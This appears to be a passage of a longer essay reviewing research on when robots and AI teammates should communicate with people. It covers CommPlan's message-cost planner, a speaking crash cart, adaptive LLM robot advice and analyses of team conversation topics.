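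The experiment is still a good counterexample to the claim that every team needs two-way messages. It tested extra communication channels under time pressure, when teammates could already see most of what they needed to know. We can learn little from it about unknown values, because nobody had private priorities to explain. In every group, the AI could also learn by watching the person, without receiving a message. People felt that the version with the module understood them better, though the module did not significantly improve their scores.

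### Costs to the sender and the receiver

Nikolaidis and colleagues write that a speaker needs time and effort to put an idea into words, especially an unfamiliar one, and that a listener has to work harder when the context is missing. They also cite an experiment in which pairs communicated through touch, and became more efficient at it only after they had practised the task while talking. Talking early can therefore save effort overall by making later talk unnecessary.

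In 2004, Jean MacMillan, Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty called this burden "communication overhead", the hidden cost of team cognition. *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Unhelkar, Li and Shah, 2020) cites their work for the point that too many messages can overload people's attention and so reduce both performance and trust. It also cites their work as evidence that successful human teams share information before anyone has to ask. Doing so saves a teammate from having to ask, but only if the sender can predict what the teammate needs.

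### CommPlan: choosing between speech, action and silence

Unhelkar and colleagues built a planner, CommPlan, that treats each message as one of the robot's possible actions. They tested it with a robot arm that pours juice while a person makes sandwiches. The two share a kitchen and cannot work at the same station at once, so each benefits from knowing where the other is going.

CommPlan needs four models. The task model describes how actions change the kitchen, and it penalises the team for collisions and for every moment until the meals are ready. The model of human behaviour predicts where the person will go next. CommPlan learned most of this model from recordings of three people who worked without messages, because recording people with a robot that communicates badly could reduce their trust. The designers then specified by hand how likely the person is to follow a command, or to avoid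 a station that the robot has said it will use.

The third model covers her replies. She answers a question with a probability of 90%, the robot receives the right answer 90% of the time, and there is a 1% chance that she volunteers her destination. The fourth gives the cost of a message, which depends on the time t since the robot last spoke:

cost = ρₐ × ρ_b^(1 − t/h) while t is less than h, and ρₐ after that.

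For the kitchen, Unhelkar and colleagues set ρₐ to 1, ρ_b to 15 and h to 3 seconds. The penalty for a message is 15 immediately after the previous one, 6.1 after one second, 2.5 after two, and 1 from three seconds onwards. The formula therefore discourages bursts of messages more than it limits their total number.

Every 0.3 seconds, the robot updates its estimate of where the person is going and chooses what to do next. It can move, pour or wait without speaking, tell her its plan, ask where she is going, or ask her to use a particular station. The planner simulates what might follow each choice and picks the one with the highest expected reward, after subtracting a penalty for any message.

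This example uses CommPlan's message costs and reply probabilities, but the other numbers are invented. The robot is about to pour juice at station 2. The person is in the pantry, and there is a 50% chance she is going there too. The team would lose 20 points if they clashed, so the expected loss if the robot says nothing is 10 points.

If the robot announces its plan, she avoids station 2 with 80% probability. The chance of a clash falls to 10%, and the expected loss, including the message, is 3. If the robot asks where she is going, it can change its own plan, but waiting for the answer adds another point to the loss. She may not answer, and the robot may mishear her, so a 14% chance of a clash remains and the expected loss is 4.8. If the robot asks her to use station 1, she agrees with 90% probability, and the expected loss is 2.

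| Expected loss | She is in the pantry | She has already left it | The robot spoke 0.3 seconds ago | The robot is 95% sure she is going to station 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 10.0 | 10.0 | **10.0** | **1.0** |
| Announce the plan | 3.0 | **3.0** | 13.4 | 1.2 |
| Ask | 4.8 | 4.8 | 15.2 | 3.0 |
| Command | **2.0** | 11.0 | 12.4 | 1.1 |

The command works only while she is in the pantry, because that is where she collects the ingredients for the next sandwich. In the last column, a question carries a high penalty and is also useless. Even if the robot heard her say "station 2", it would probably have misheard her, so it would keep its plan. The real planner also looks several steps ahead, so it might wait a few seconds until the penalty for a message is low again.

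Unhelkar and colleagues compared a robot using CommPlan with a silent robot and one that followed hand-written rules. Under these rules, the robot announced each new activity, asked a question when it was very unsure where the person was going, and gave a command when it expected a clash. The rules also discouraged messages in quick succession, as CommPlan did. Each of the 15 participants worked with all three robots.

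| Average result | Silent | Hand-written rules | CommPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | −292 | −312 | −236 |
| Time to finish | 95.4 s | 98.7 s | 88.4 s |
| Robot messages | 0 | 4.4 | 5.4 |

CommPlan earned a significantly higher reward than either of the other robots. The differences in time (p = 0.11) and in participants' opinions were not significant. The reward also penalised collisions, so some of the gain may have come from safer movement rather than speed.

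In MIT CSAIL's *Teaching robots workplace etiquette*, Shen Li, who worked on CommPlan, compares many hand-written rules to "a co-worker who keeps bugging you on Slack". In the experiment, however, the robot with such rules sent fewer messages than CommPlan and still did worse. Its messages probably came at the wrong time or contained the wrong information, so limiting the number of messages would not have fixed the problem.

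The experiment does not show how much the person's replies contributed, because every version of the robot that could speak could also listen. Some participants wanted more "back and forth" with the robot, but the burger cooks found messages a burden. One likely reason for the difference is that the kitchen robot used speech, which leaves a person's hands free.

CommPlan also assumes that the robot knows the task's goal. To use it for the commander's scouts, designers would have to include her weights among the things the robot cannot observe. Asking about her weights would then be more useful than asking about her next destination, because the answer would improve many later decisions.

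### A crash cart that says "Drawer 1"

A message can reduce a person's workload if it replaces a harder job. Tanjim, St. George and colleagues studied this in *Help or Hindrance* (2025) with a robotic crash cart, which holds the supplies a hospital team needs in an emergency. In the main study, 84 people worked in teams of three or four to treat a dummy patient. The cart could help them find supplies and remind them when to give medication.

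Each team did three five-minute procedures. In one, the cart said the number of the drawer they needed and flashed its lights as a medication reminder. In another, it flashed the lights on the right drawer and spoke the reminder. In the third, it gave no help.

People reported the lowest workload when the cart spoke the drawer numbers and used lights for reminders. They also found this version the most useful and the easiest to use. The version with speech and lights swapped came second, and the silent cart came last. The differences between versions accounted for 38–45% of the variation in the usefulness ratings for which the researchers report a figure, but only 8–16% of the variation in workload.

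People can see a light on a drawer only if they are looking at the cart, but they can hear a spoken number wherever they stand. Tanjim and colleagues warn that speech may work less well in a noisy hospital, where staff already hear too many alarms.

In a pilot study with 19 other people, the cart said "Kindly open drawer 1", and participants often started searching before it had finished. The researchers shortened the message to "Drawer 1" and numbered the drawers so nobody had to count them.

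Tanjim and colleagues report only the participants' own ratings, so the study does not show that the teams treated the patient faster or better. Their analysis also treats the 84 people as independent, although members of the same team shared an experience, which makes the evidence weaker than it looks. And since the two helpful versions combined spoken drawer numbers with silent reminders, it is unclear which made the difference.

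A researcher, not the cart, followed the team's conversation and decided when the cart should signal. The team therefore benefited from a listener without having to address the cart. An autonomous cart would have to understand overlapping speech in a noisy room or ask people to repeat themselves.

### How often a robot should give advice

In *Effect of Adaptive Communication Support on LLM-powered Human-Robot Collaboration*, Liu, Shrutika and colleagues (2024) varied how much a simulated robot talked. In a cooking game, 16 people worked with four versions of the robot on easy, medium and hard kitchen layouts. The silent version never used language, and the passive one answered only when the person spoke to it. The active version also suggested a strategy about every 20 seconds, and the "superactive" one told the person how to do every step.

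On the easy layout, teams with the passive robot did best, averaging 83.6 points. On the medium layout, teams with the superactive robot outscored them. On the hard layout, teams with the active robot did best and those with the superactive robot came second. Participants found that the robot gave too little useful help with the hard layout, and one complained of having to give it long instructions. Frequent advice from a robot that could not solve the problem gave participants more to read and correct.

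People rated the robot as more intelligent and generally more trustworthy the more it talked. But on the easy layout, more than half preferred the silent robot, even though its teams scored lowest.

These scores probably understate the time talking took, because the game stopped during discussions of strategy and even a long conversation used none of the 60 seconds that each team had to cook. A correct soup was worth 53 points, so a team's score depended largely on whether it finished zero, one or two soups. Liu and colleagues call some score differences significant but report no test statistics for them. They also give inconsistent figures for the passive robot, whose score on the easy layout is 83.6 in one place and close to 40 in another.

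The researchers suggest that a robot should choose how much to say by comparing the difficulty of the task with the person's ability and its own. Constant guidance makes sense when the task is too hard for the person but not for the robot. If it is too hard for both, the robot should speak less often, because its advice may be wrong. This is a sensible hypothesis, but the researchers developed it from these results and did not test it with new participants. A robot would also need some way to recognise that a task is too hard for it.

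### The content of messages and their number

A 2018 meta-analysis by Shannon Marlow and colleagues found that a team's performance was more closely related to the quality of its communication than to the frequency. This fits the results for CommPlan, which did better than the robot with fixed rules while sending about one more message.

In *TRIBE* (August 2026), Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues tried to predict teams' scores from what their members talked about. Their main data came from 111 three-person teams that each did two simulated rescue missions. A program found 12 recurring topics in the transcripts, measured each topic's share of the conversation in each mission, and sorted the missions into eight groups with similar conversations. The groups' average scores ranged from 421 to 635, and the groups accounted for 18.5% of the variation in scores. The researchers later raised this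 to 25.4% with different statistical methods.

With the first 10% of a mission's transcript, the program placed the mission in the right group 47% of the time, compared with 16% for always guessing the largest group. With half of the transcript, it was correct 90% of the time. An AI teammate could use such a forecast to decide when to offer help, but it would still have to work out what to say.

Better conversations did not necessarily cause the better scores. In the four strongest groups, 71% to 89% of the missions were second attempts, while three of the four weakest groups consisted mostly of first attempts. Practice may have changed both how the teams talked and how well they did. Failing may also change how a team talks.

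Some of the teams had an AI adviser, which sent them messages but did not take part in their work. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues checked whether a team moved to a stronger or weaker conversation group after each piece of advice. For five of the six AI advisers, moves to a weaker group were slightly more common than moves to a stronger one. The sixth did better, with 32.5% of its messages followed by a move up and 20% by a move down, compared with 30.7% and 25.2% for human advisers. But it had been given more low-performing teams than any other adviser, and these had more room to improve.

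### When each direction repays its cost

Whether private information is worth sending depends partly on how many later decisions it improves. Suppose sending a message lowers the team's score by 3 points. If the message tells a partner to fetch lettuce and improves one action, adding 2 points, the team loses 1 point overall. If it tells the scouts what the commander values and adds 0.5 points in each of 16 later rounds, the team gains 5 points overall.

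A person's messages to a machine are therefore most worthwhile when they contain lasting information that the machine can't observe, such as her priorities or a rule it must never break. She can often give this information before the work starts, when an interruption does little harm. If the machine can see what she is doing, as in the burger game, it should learn from that before asking her. A question is worth the interruption when the answer could change what the machine does and a mistake would be serious.

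A machine's message to a person is most worthwhile when it saves her more effort than it takes to understand. For someone looking for an item, "Drawer 1" saves a search and takes only a moment to hear. The message must also arrive while she can still use it, and the machine must be right often enough that she does not have to check everything it says.

Two-way communication makes sense when each side has information the other needs, or when an easy announcement from the machine saves the person from sending a more demanding message, as in the example with two routes. The machine can then state its plan briefly and give its reasons if the person asks. The scouts' game took about ten minutes longer with full explanations than with brief ones. Students in a turn-based game have time for that, but a commander whose bombs are on timers may not.
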